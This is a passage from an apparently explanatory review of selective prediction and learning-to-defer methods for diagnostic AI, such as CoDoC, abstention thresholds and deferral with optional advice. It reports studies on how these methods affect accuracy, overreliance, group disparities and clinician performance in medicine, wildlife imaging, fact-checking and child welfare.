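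The gain of nine would disappear, and the total would return to 900, if clinicians' accuracy on the 100 deferred cases fell from 70% to 61%. Clinicians who know that the model has abstained might do that much worse than clinicians working alone. A hospital might also misjudge the initial 70%. If it had measured that accuracy on only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 79%, so clinicians might never have had an advantage.

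None of the three options removes the 21 errors among the high-confidence cases. These errors are probably the most likely to cause overreliance, because the clinician sees them marked with the same high confidence as the 679 correct predictions. To find them, clinicians would have to recheck about 33 cases for every error, knowing that the model is almost always right in this group.

### Errors that recalibration cannot remove

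Recalibrating an overconfident model improves confidence flags much more than it improves abstention. Suppose the designers find that predictions shown at 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, and they lower every score to match the observed accuracy. The patients' scores stay in the same order, so a model that withholds its least confident 10% of predictions withholds the same cases as before.

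Rabanser and Papernot analysed why real models fall short of the perfect ranking in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). Some cases are ambiguous even for the best possible model, and some models are too simple for the task. The confidence score may rank cases in the wrong order, and a small test set adds random error. Flaws in training and changes in the data account for the rest of the gap. In their experiments on photographs, a common method of recalibration made confidence much more accurate but hardly narrowed the gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed it the most, because it reordered the cases.

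The benefit can be small in medical images. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) also combined five networks, and the average selective risk across all levels of coverage fell only from 3.24% to 3.10%. The risk was higher, at 4.50%, when they measured uncertainty by the disagreement between the networks, so a more elaborate measure of uncertainty can be worse than the model's own probability.

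### When a higher threshold makes things worse

Doku proves that raising the threshold can never reduce accuracy if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. Accuracy at a given threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy in the band just above the threshold and the accuracy in the cases above that band, so removing a band that is more accurate than the rest lowers the average. Designers can check for this condition before they install a model by dividing past cases into confidence bands and comparing their accuracy.

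Doku also argues that whether abstention works depends on why the model is uncertain. It should work when the model has too little data, as with a rare diagnosis, because the number of similar past cases is a good guide to confidence. That number can mislead when conditions have changed since training. For example, a hospital's thousands of pneumonia records could be a poor guide if a new virus starts to cause most cases.

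The main evidence comes from a model that predicted film ratings and based its confidence on how many past ratings it had for the viewer and the film. For new viewers, the typical error fell from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the model withheld up to 25% of its predictions. For ratings made later than the training data, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 stars when the model withheld 10%, but rose to 1.035 at 25%. Updating the thresholds with recent ratings did not help. Disagreement between five models was a better measure of uncertainty, and using it reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001 stars.

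The differences are small, and the failure appeared in only one dataset. No band in the hospital records broke the condition, which Doku attributes to uncertainty that came mainly from missing data. But the main evidence for that explanation is the steady improvement itself, so the hospital result cannot also confirm the theory.

### Rare conditions

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* that abstention could make predictions worse in intensive care. Their models used patients' records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions each patient had. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher score to a patient with a condition than to one without it. The most accurate standard model did this 73.9% of the time when it predicted for everyone, but 70.5% of the time on average across a range of thresholds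 for withholding uncertain predictions.

This model appeared well calibrated, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. But the average error was 49 points among patients who had a condition, compared with 9 among those who did not. The 49-point error shows that many missed diagnoses look confident, so a threshold on confidence will not withhold them. It doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong. If 5% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a 5% chance of it, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet every patient who has the condition gets a confident "no".

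The same arithmetic suggests why abstention can backfire. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is greatest when the predicted probability is 50%. For a rare condition, a patient with a 40% chance may be among the hospital's most likely cases, but a rule that withholds the most uncertain predictions would withhold that patient's prediction early. The clinician would lose a useful warning and still see confident low scores for patients whose condition the model had missed.

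Lechuga López and colleagues gave more weight to patients with rare conditions during training. This raised the average with abstention from 70.5% to 76.4%, but the improvements for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

### A threshold moved to new patients

The error guarantees assume that new patients resemble the patients whose cases were used to set the threshold. Sadib and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. For each ultrasound image of a thyroid lump, their model recommended a biopsy, suggested that none was necessary, or abstained and sent the image to a radiologist. They developed the model on 5,000 images and then applied the same thresholds to 614 images from another collection.

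| | Original collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Images with cancer | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were right | 95.1% | 62.4% |

The model abstained twice as often on the unfamiliar images, as a safeguard should, but more than a third of its remaining biopsy recommendations were for harmless lumps. The researchers had chosen a stricter setting in advance as their main test. That setting sent 83.7% of the images to a radiologist, and still only 76.6% of the biopsy recommendations were right, compared with a target of 95%.

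The share of the model's biopsy recommendations that were right fell to 62.4% in the new collection, partly because that collection had a smaller share of cancers. If the model had recommended biopsies for the same shares of cancers and harmless lumps as before, about 83% of its recommendations would have been right. The rest of the drop comes from worse performance. The model recommended a biopsy for about 22% of harmless lumps in the new collection, compared with 10% in the original. The two collections also marked the lumps differently, which affected how the researchers cropped the images, so differences between the patients don't explain all of the change.

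Rabanser and Papernot found a similar problem when a cancer-detection model received images from a hospital that had not supplied its training data. The model's ranking moved further from the ideal, and abstention no longer isolated the easy cases. A hospital that buys a selective model therefore needs to check the threshold on its own patients, and again when its scanners or patients change.

### Groups that abstention leaves behind

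An abstention threshold can reduce the average error rate and still harm some patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five image and text datasets in which models tend to learn shortcuts. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often drain this fluid through a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube or another device instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no device, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

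Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the results were much less favourable for the group on which each model did worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, this group's accuracy fell. On the chest X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In a set of paired sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% as the share of cases the model answered fell to half, but accuracy for the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups widened.

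Abstention can lower a model's accuracy on the predictions it still shows, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that 100 patients have fluid but no chest tube. The model detects the fluid in 40 of them, but with high confidence in only 10, because the tube it usually relies on is missing. It misses the fluid in the other 60, and in 40 of these it is confident that there is none. Without abstention, the model is right for 40% of the patients. If it withholds its 50 low-confidence predictions, it is right for 10 of the remaining 50, or 20%. The clinician then sees 40 wrong predictions instead of 60, but the share of displayed predictions that falsely reassure rises from 60% to 80%.

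The same problem limits how much a confidence threshold could help with Jabbour and colleagues' age-biased model. A rule that withholds only uncertain predictions would probably still show the model's high pneumonia scores for the oldest patients.

Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group before the model abstains. Abstention then improved accuracy for each group. The method needs training data that identify the groups, so it cannot protect patients whose shared characteristic nobody has recorded.

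## Deferral rules learned from past clinical readings

In the worked example with 1,000 cases, the designers compared the accuracy of the model and the clinicians at each confidence level, and deferred only where the clinicians did better. Learning to defer automates this comparison. A second model is trained on past cases that both the AI and clinicians have assessed, then estimates which of them is more likely to be right on each new case. Most versions are partial automation, because the AI's answer stands unless the system defers.

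### One objective for the model and the clinician

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea of learning when to defer and illustrated it with a model that detects melanoma. If the model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, an ordinary abstention rule would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, patients do better when the model answers despite its uncertainty. For an illness that the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than it would based on its confidence alone.

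The aim is therefore to minimise the errors of the whole system. For each case, let *r* be 1 if the system defers and 0 if the model decides. Let *m* be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and *h* be 1 if the human's answer is wrong, and otherwise 0. The system's error rate is the average over all cases of

(1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × *h*

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the best rule is to defer whenever the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the model. Under this rule, a model with a 90% chance of being right should defer to a clinician with a 95% chance, but a model with a 55% chance should not defer to a clinician with a 50% chance. Madras and colleagues prove that abstention with a constant penalty, as in Chow's rule, is the special case of deferral in which the clinician does equally well on all inputs.

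Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as another possible diagnosis. Each training case includes the patient's data, the true diagnosis and the clinician's answer. Training pushes the model towards the true diagnosis and, if the clinician was right, also towards "defer". The model therefore doesn't have to be as accurate on cases that clinicians handle well.

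Their illustration has two groups of cases and a model that can only separate two classes with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, it draws a compromise line that probably fits neither group well. If it is trained alongside an expert who is always right about the larger group, it can defer that group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one. However, such a model may perform poorly on the cases it defers, and so be of little use as a second opinion on them.

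Hospitals can rarely train a model this way because they buy diagnostic software that they cannot alter. Regulators may also require the software to stay fixed, so a hospital's deferral rule usually has to work from the software's output alone.

### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a deferral rule from Google that is learned from past clinical readings. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in the preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It doesn't use the image. A few hundred cases are typically enough, according to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023).

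CoDoC builds its rule in four steps:

1. The designers fix the score above which the AI's answer counts as "disease".
2. They choose how much weight to give to missed disease and how much to false alarms.
3. CoDoC estimates from the past cases how well the AI and the clinicians do at each score, and calculates which has the advantage.
4. It defers at the scores where the clinicians have the advantage and accepts the AI's answer everywhere else.

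Under CoDoC, the AI typically decides cases with very low or very high scores and clinicians decide the rest. A search for the best pair of confidence thresholds would give a similar result, and on large datasets the two methods performed almost identically. With few past cases, however, many pairs of thresholds fit equally well, and some fail on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which helped most when data were scarce.

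The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and a further opinion may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided some cases alone and sent the rest through this double reading. They report 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and a 66% cut in clinicians' workload.

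The gain looks slightly smaller in the detailed figures. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, so the share of healthy women recalled fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about a fifth. The number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. If a deferred case needs the usual number of readings, software alone would have read the mammograms of about two thirds of the women.

Another version deferred to a single reader and needed fewer human readings, only 0.15 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues call it more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Their statistical test allowed sensitivity to fall by up to five percentage points without being counted as worse, which is a generous margin for cancer screening.

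### Tuberculosis systems that deferral could not improve

The second test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis centres in Dhaka. A suspicious X-ray is followed by a laboratory test of the patient's sputum, so each false positive leads to an unnecessary test. Three radiologists and five commercial AI systems had read the X-rays independently. The radiologists' sensitivity was 89.4% and their specificity was 62.4%.

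| AI system | Sensitivity, AI alone | Specificity, AI alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | Specificity with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 62.5% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 62.7% | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 67.9% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 69.1% | 91.8% | 71.7% |

For the first three systems, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with almost no change in sensitivity, but it required one human reading for every three or four patients. The last two systems also appear to gain specificity, but they lose a point or more of sensitivity. Either of these two could have made much the same trade on its own by requiring a higher score before calling an X-ray suspicious.

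Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped systems 4 and 5. They allowed CoDoC up to ten separate deferral zones and fitted it to the test cases themselves, an advantage it would not have in practice. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. No rule based only on those systems' scores could have done much better, because the scores could not be used to identify a set of cases on which the radiologists had a useful advantage. A hospital with enough past readings could run the same check before it adopts a deferral system.

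All of these results are retrospective. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as "purely theoretical" and not used in real clinics. Whenever CoDoC deferred, the researchers used the opinion a clinician had already given on that case.

### Deferral with or without advice

Under CoDoC, a clinician who receives a deferred case gets no help from the AI. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option. Its system can let the AI decide, defer to a radiologist alone, or defer to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. The University of Oxford team tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Each decision concerned one of 14 possible findings, such as a fracture or fluid around the lung.

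| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI help | 92.3% |
| Ordinary deferral | 92.0% |
| Deferral with optional help | 97.5% |

If the system judges all 14 findings on every X-ray, 92.3% accuracy means about 1.1 errors per X-ray and 97.5% means about 0.35. The best version deferred 38% of the decisions and left the rest to the AI. Ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone.

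The radiologist in this comparison is a composite that Sun and colleagues made by pooling several people's readings. They pooled them because different combinations of up to ten people had read each X-ray, which left too few readings per person to learn anyone's strengths. Pooling tends to cancel individual mistakes, so the composite may be more consistent than any one doctor. It is a particularly poor substitute for the clinician in the use they suggest, a night shift when the only one available may not be the right specialist.

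The system also reached 97.5% when it received only the name of the finding. Adding the AI's output did not help, and adding the image often made performance worse. A rule based only on the finding must treat every patient with the same finding alike, for example by always showing the AI's output for fractures and always leaving an enlarged heart to the AI. Such a rule may be a good way to divide work between people and software, but it cannot safeguard against wrong predictions because it cannot identify the unusual patient whose fracture the AI has misread.

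Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger collections, where they had to simulate the AI and the effect of its help. To match the real data, they set the accuracy of radiologists with AI help between that of the AI and that of radiologists alone for nearly every finding. If that pattern holds in the real data, the best choice for most findings is either the AI or the radiologist alone. Ordinary deferral could choose either one, so it should then have captured much of the gain, and its failure is puzzling. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, learning accidental patterns in a small dataset. The 5.5-point difference between the two designs could therefore reflect a training failure more than the value of optional help.

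On the two larger collections, ordinary deferral beat both the AI and the radiologists, and the version with optional help did better still, at 98.8% and 96.9%. But the researchers had made the simulated errors depend on the finding, so the system learned a pattern they had built in.

### Hiding advice that is likely to mislead

A hospital can also use past readings to decide when to show advice, while clinicians still decide every case. This is selective prediction, but the rule for showing advice is based on how clinicians respond to a prediction as well as whether it is right.

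A team at Peking University Third Hospital tested an AI that diagnoses tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 MRI scans with and without the AI's diagnosis, in random order and two weeks apart. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. In the 8,000 readings with the AI, clinicians corrected a wrong diagnosis 833 times and changed a right one to a wrong one 132 times. Those 132 readings made up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made with the AI.

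Clinicians who had made the right diagnosis without the AI followed its wrong diagnosis about 24% of the time. Those who had made the wrong diagnosis without it accepted its right one about 97% of the time. Some of these changes would have happened without the AI, since people do not read a scan the same way twice.

The experiment also tested confidence flags, with discouraging results. The screen showed the AI's confidence with a colour, and the researchers had warned clinicians that diagnoses at 25% or 50% confidence were highly unreliable. Wrong advice still misled clinicians most often when the screen showed 25%. In later interviews with 20 of the clinicians, none thought the AI had misled them.

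The researchers then estimated, for each AI score, whether the advice was more likely to correct or mislead a clinician. It was more likely to mislead for scores between about 0.10 and 0.88, a range that included 16 of the 200 scans. They calculated what would have happened if the software had hidden its advice on those 16 scans.

| | All advice shown | Advice hidden on 16 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses overturned | 132 | 77 |
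| Wrong diagnoses corrected | 833 | 806 |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 |

Hiding the advice removed 42% of the cases of overreliance but only 9% of all mistakes, which would raise accuracy from about 96.4% to 96.7%. The other 77 overturned diagnoses came from scans where the AI was wrong and its score was close to 0 or 1. A rule based on the score cannot remove these without also hiding most of the good advice.

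Even the small gain may be an overestimate. The researchers chose the range from the same readings they then used to measure the gain, so part of the gain could be luck. They also calculated the effect of hiding the advice by replacing each affected reading with the same clinician's unaided one, without having any clinician read scans under the rule.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to emergency departments, using records from two US hospitals. The tasks included predicting which arriving patients would die or need intensive care and which would return within 30 days of discharge. A second model, the auditor, hid predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, hiding its doubtful predictions gave better results than clinicians alone,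 without widening differences in error rates by race, age or gender. That comparison does not show that hiding predictions helped, because advice from a more accurate AI might have improved the results even with no predictions hidden.

The clinicians' original decisions were real, but their responses to the AI were simulated. Brown and colleagues assumed that clinicians would accept every warning about a patient who was elderly, took many medicines, had five or more chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint, and 20% of warnings about other patients. The simulated clinicians also ignored any prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought, so false reassurance, which can lead clinicians to miss disease, could not occur.

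### Whether clinicians do better on the deferred cases

Like plain abstention, deferral improves accuracy only if clinicians are better than the AI on the cases deferred to them. That was true in the British mammography data and for three of the tuberculosis systems, but deferral could improve almost nothing for the two strongest tuberculosis systems.

In principle, even an AI that is far more accurate than clinicians on average can gain from deferral. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of a hospital's hardest cases and physicians are right on 40%. Deferring every hard case to physicians would triple the errors. But if physicians would be right on 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong, a perfect rule that deferred only those cases would raise accuracy to 88%. A real rule has to identify them from the AI's confidence or some other clue, and it might find very few. The comparison would change if the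 deferred cases went to specialists, or to a doctor who can examine the patient.

The 2026 conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School that also considers the clinician's confidence. Rajpurkar's team found that an AI model outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists on chest X-rays, yet AI help did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made radiologists worse. Rajpurkar suggests that the AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure. The harm from uncertain advice is a reason to hide it, but if the AI is more accurate than most radiologists even when it is unsure, it could still be better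 to have the AI read those cases.

### Whether clinicians behave as they did in the old data

A deferral rule also assumes that clinicians will read deferred cases as well as they read similar cases in the past. Differences between individual clinicians seem manageable. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on British readers whose opinions it had not learned from, and it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for each of them. A harder problem is that deferral gives clinicians a selected set of cases instead of the usual mixture.

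*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that three deferral methods deferred far too many cases of whichever class was rare in training. In one chest X-ray dataset for detecting collapsed lungs, the rare class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the systems deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rare class.

The researchers tested how a skewed selection affects people by asking 226 online participants to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of each kind, while others saw sets in which one kind made up 90%. Participants correctly classified 72% of smooth galaxies in the balanced set, 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when few were. Overall, they got about 75% of images right in the balanced set and 65% in the skewed ones.

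This is the reverse of a well-known problem in airport security and cancer screening, where people tend to miss things they rarely see. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a fairly even mixture and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. In the skewed sets, the longer the run before they switched, the more often the switch was wrong. Students make a similar mistake when they change a multiple-choice answer because too many in a row have been "B".

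The result may not carry over to radiologists, who know that most X-rays show no collapsed lung, because the participants were not experts and nobody told them what mixture to expect. The deferred X-rays would also contain a very different mixture from the skewed galaxy sets. If 3.2% of all X-rays show a collapsed lung, the deferral rates above imply that 12–16% of the deferred ones would. That is four or five times the usual share, but still a small minority. The experiment does show that accuracy measured on one mixture of cases may not hold for another, even when the images come from the same pool.

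Deferral can also pass on a clinician's biases. Madras and colleagues point out that if doctors' decisions are less fair to one group of patients than the model's, the system should defer fewer of that group's cases. In women over 70, the mammography AI produced more false positives than human readers, and CoDoC deferred more of their cases even though it had no data on which patients were in that group. This recovered much of the lost specificity, though the result was still no better than the readers alone.

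Clinicians' accuracy can change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule trained on the average of these figures would defer too few cases to radiologists in the early morning and too many in the late morning.

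Mou and colleagues built deferral systems that allow for this and tested them on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tires during the day and partly recovers after a break. They measured how often each system gave a higher score to a patient with a finding than to one without it. The rate was 79.2% for ordinary deferral, 83.7% for a system with a separate rule for each part of the day, and 83.6% for one that also tracked whether the radiologist's recent answers had been right.

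Knowing the time of day was therefore enough in this test. This is useful in practice because a hospital seldom learns within the hour whether a reading was correct. Tracking recent answers should matter more when someone departs from their usual pattern, and in a related test with photographs it helped when the simulated expert's accuracy suddenly dropped. However, the system gets results only for the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no results that could show they have recovered.

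The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. They also tested the methods on photographs, using real answers from three people whose accuracy had declined as they worked. Allowing for the decline raised the system's accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

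A system like this gives more cases to the software as the clinician tires, so fewer cases get any human oversight. Mou and colleagues argue that clinicians should remain able to overrule it. They also warn that a running record of each person's mistakes could be used to monitor staff, and they want hospitals to use the record only for deferral.

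## Deferral outside medicine

Most tests of deferral rules reuse decisions that clinicians made without knowing that a model would defer to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) instead gave people images that a model had deferred and varied the accompanying message.

The images came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which conservationists use to study wildlife. About seven in ten show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. The model scores each image for the presence of an animal and defers when the score falls between two thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds so that people would have to look at only about 1% of the images. At 10 seconds an image, that would take about three hours a month, compared with about 300 hours to look at every image.

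The deferred images are hard. In a test on about 150,000 images, the model's predictions were correct for 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

### Four messages about the same images

In the experiment, 198 online participants each judged 80 deferred images, 20 in each of four conditions: no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the notice and the prediction. Participants did not know that the model had deferred on every image. In the table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

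| Message | Participants correct |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56% |
| Deferral and prediction | about 59% |

The notice raised participants' average from 57.4% to 60.4%, and the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both differences were statistically significant.

When the notice came without a prediction, it raised participants' accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, although simulations assume it has no effect on how well people decide. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated harder because they took the notice as a sign that the image was difficult, but the researchers did not record how long participants looked at the images.

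The gain may be partly an artefact of the study design. Every participant saw all four kinds of message, so some may have assumed that an image without a notice was easy for the model and looked at it less carefully. If so, 58.4% is lower than people would score with no model at all.

The notice also doesn't seem to have helped with the images that the model got wrong. When participants saw no prediction, they were right on about half of those images, with or without the notice. The gain therefore came mostly from images that the model had got right. That is still useful, because deferring discards the model's correct answers too, and people then get some of those images wrong.

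### Why wrong predictions did more harm than right ones did good

On images that the model got wrong, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points below the 50.6% in the other conditions. Guessing would have given 50%. On images that the model got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points over seeing no message.

Bondi and colleagues attribute this to people and the model tending to err on the same images. Without any message, participants agreed with the model on 69.6% of the images it got right, so showing them a correct prediction could change few answers. They agreed with it on only 44.9% of the images it got wrong, so showing them a wrong prediction could change more.

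The results fit this account well. On images that the model got right, about 34% of unaided answers were wrong, and seeing the prediction reduced that by 5.1 percentage points, or about 15% of the wrong answers. On images that it got wrong, about 51% of unaided answers were right, and seeing the prediction reduced that by 8.7 points, or about 17% of the right answers. Participants who disagreed with the model therefore switched to its answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The prediction raised agreement with the model more when participants were unsure, by 11.6 points for low-confidence judgements compared with 4.5 for high-confidence ones.

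The size of the harm depends on how the researchers chose the images. They picked the 80 so that the model was right on exactly half, and at that rate showing its predictions lowered participants' performance by about 1.8 points on average (half of 8.7 minus half of 5.1). The model was right on 57.7% of all the deferred images, where the same effects would lower performance by only about 0.7 points. If it had been right on more than about 63%, showing its predictions would have helped.

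The choice of images also exaggerates the participants' advantage over the model, which appears to be 58.4% to 50%. With the real mixture of deferred images, they would have scored about 60% without a message, against the model's 57.7%. Bondi and colleagues had planned their system using labels from the project's volunteers, who were right on 96.1% of images overall, including easy ones.

Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold for every dataset, use or level of expertise. Two experts who work with the Serengeti images took the same survey, and both did better with the notice, though the other effects differed. Jabbour and colleagues later studied the same question with clinicians.

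### Showing evidence without a verdict

If a model's answer misleads people on deferred cases, showing them only the material it was based on might be better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with a fact-checking task. Online workers judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and a second AI searched the web and made its own judgement.

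The checking AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided workers was right on 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences, with separate groups of workers. Individual workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. Where the AI's verdict was right, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers, and where it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided workers. Workers who saw the verdict together with the reasoning or the confidence score did significantly worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong. Showing the confidence score did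 not protect these workers from wrong verdicts, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated and always low.

The benefit of showing evidence alone is less certain. Of the nine kinds of help tested, it was the only one that significantly improved accuracy, and if none of the nine worked, a result this strong would still appear by chance about one time in five. In a later test with the same pool of workers, who had by then gained practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. This matters for doctors because help that suits a novice may not suit someone with experience.

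A broader test found less to gain from deferral. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared online workers with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. Sending low-confidence questions to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was wrong and the human majority right on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better a guide than chance.

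On 122 of the questions where the model was least confident, people answered 28.4% correctly alone and 38.3% correctly when they saw its two most likely answers. The model answered 37.7% correctly. Seeing the answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The researchers call this overreliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition because people did no worse with help than alone. The result still shows that help from a model rarely enables people to catch its errors. Specialists might have caught more errors, and a stronger model would have made fewer.

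### Child-welfare staff who overrode wrong scores

In all these experiments, people had little information that the model lacked. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied experienced staff who had much more. The staff answer a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate.

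In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of earlier welfare contacts, criminal history and other dealings with public services. If the tool rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The tool never defers, so it gives advice on every decision. The case is relevant because a technical fault made some of that advice wrong, which created a natural experiment.

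For a time, the software misread some records as zero, so some of the scores it showed were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label at roughly the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

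Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode the wrong labels more often but still followed more than half. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding, and some of the families labelled by mistake may have warranted a visit anyway.

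The staff had taken the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Their decisions also seem to have been sound. More than half of the reports with understated scores from 11 to 15 that staff chose to investigate led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other reports in that range.

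This does not prove that anyone noticed a wrong score. A worker who listened to the caller and judged the danger to be high would have opened an investigation regardless of the score shown. "Wrong" here also means different from the recalculated score, which is itself a prediction. Some recalculated scores used information that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered much less than the fault.

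The most important thing these staff had that experimental subjects lack was the call itself, which the tool did not use. In the Serengeti experiment, people and the model were given the same images and tended to fail on the same ones, whereas a database error does not change a caller's account of a child's injuries. The staff could also open the original records, which the fault had not affected. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they had the authority to disagree with it. They also worked with it for months, with real children at risk.

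De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate these factors because they had only records of past decisions. Independent information is unlikely to be enough by itself. The hospital clinicians who saw a biased model's predictions also had each patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and their accuracy still fell. But those clinicians used the model for only a few minutes, in a test where nobody could be harmed.

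The kind of decision may also affect how readily people defer. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where there is a right answer to find, while studies in which people ignore algorithms mostly involve forecasts of what someone will do. A child-welfare score is a forecast, so hotline staff may have been more willing than clinicians to discount an algorithm's output.

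As staff turn over, fewer of them will have experience working without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after 2016, who never had to work from the raw records alone, would catch the same errors. The same question applies to radiologists who train with software from the first day.

### How a backlog changes the best rule

Deferral also depends on having someone available to take the case. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023 (Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*), which is four million posts a month per reviewer. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each post and worked 160 hours a month would see about 19,000 of them, or 0.5%.

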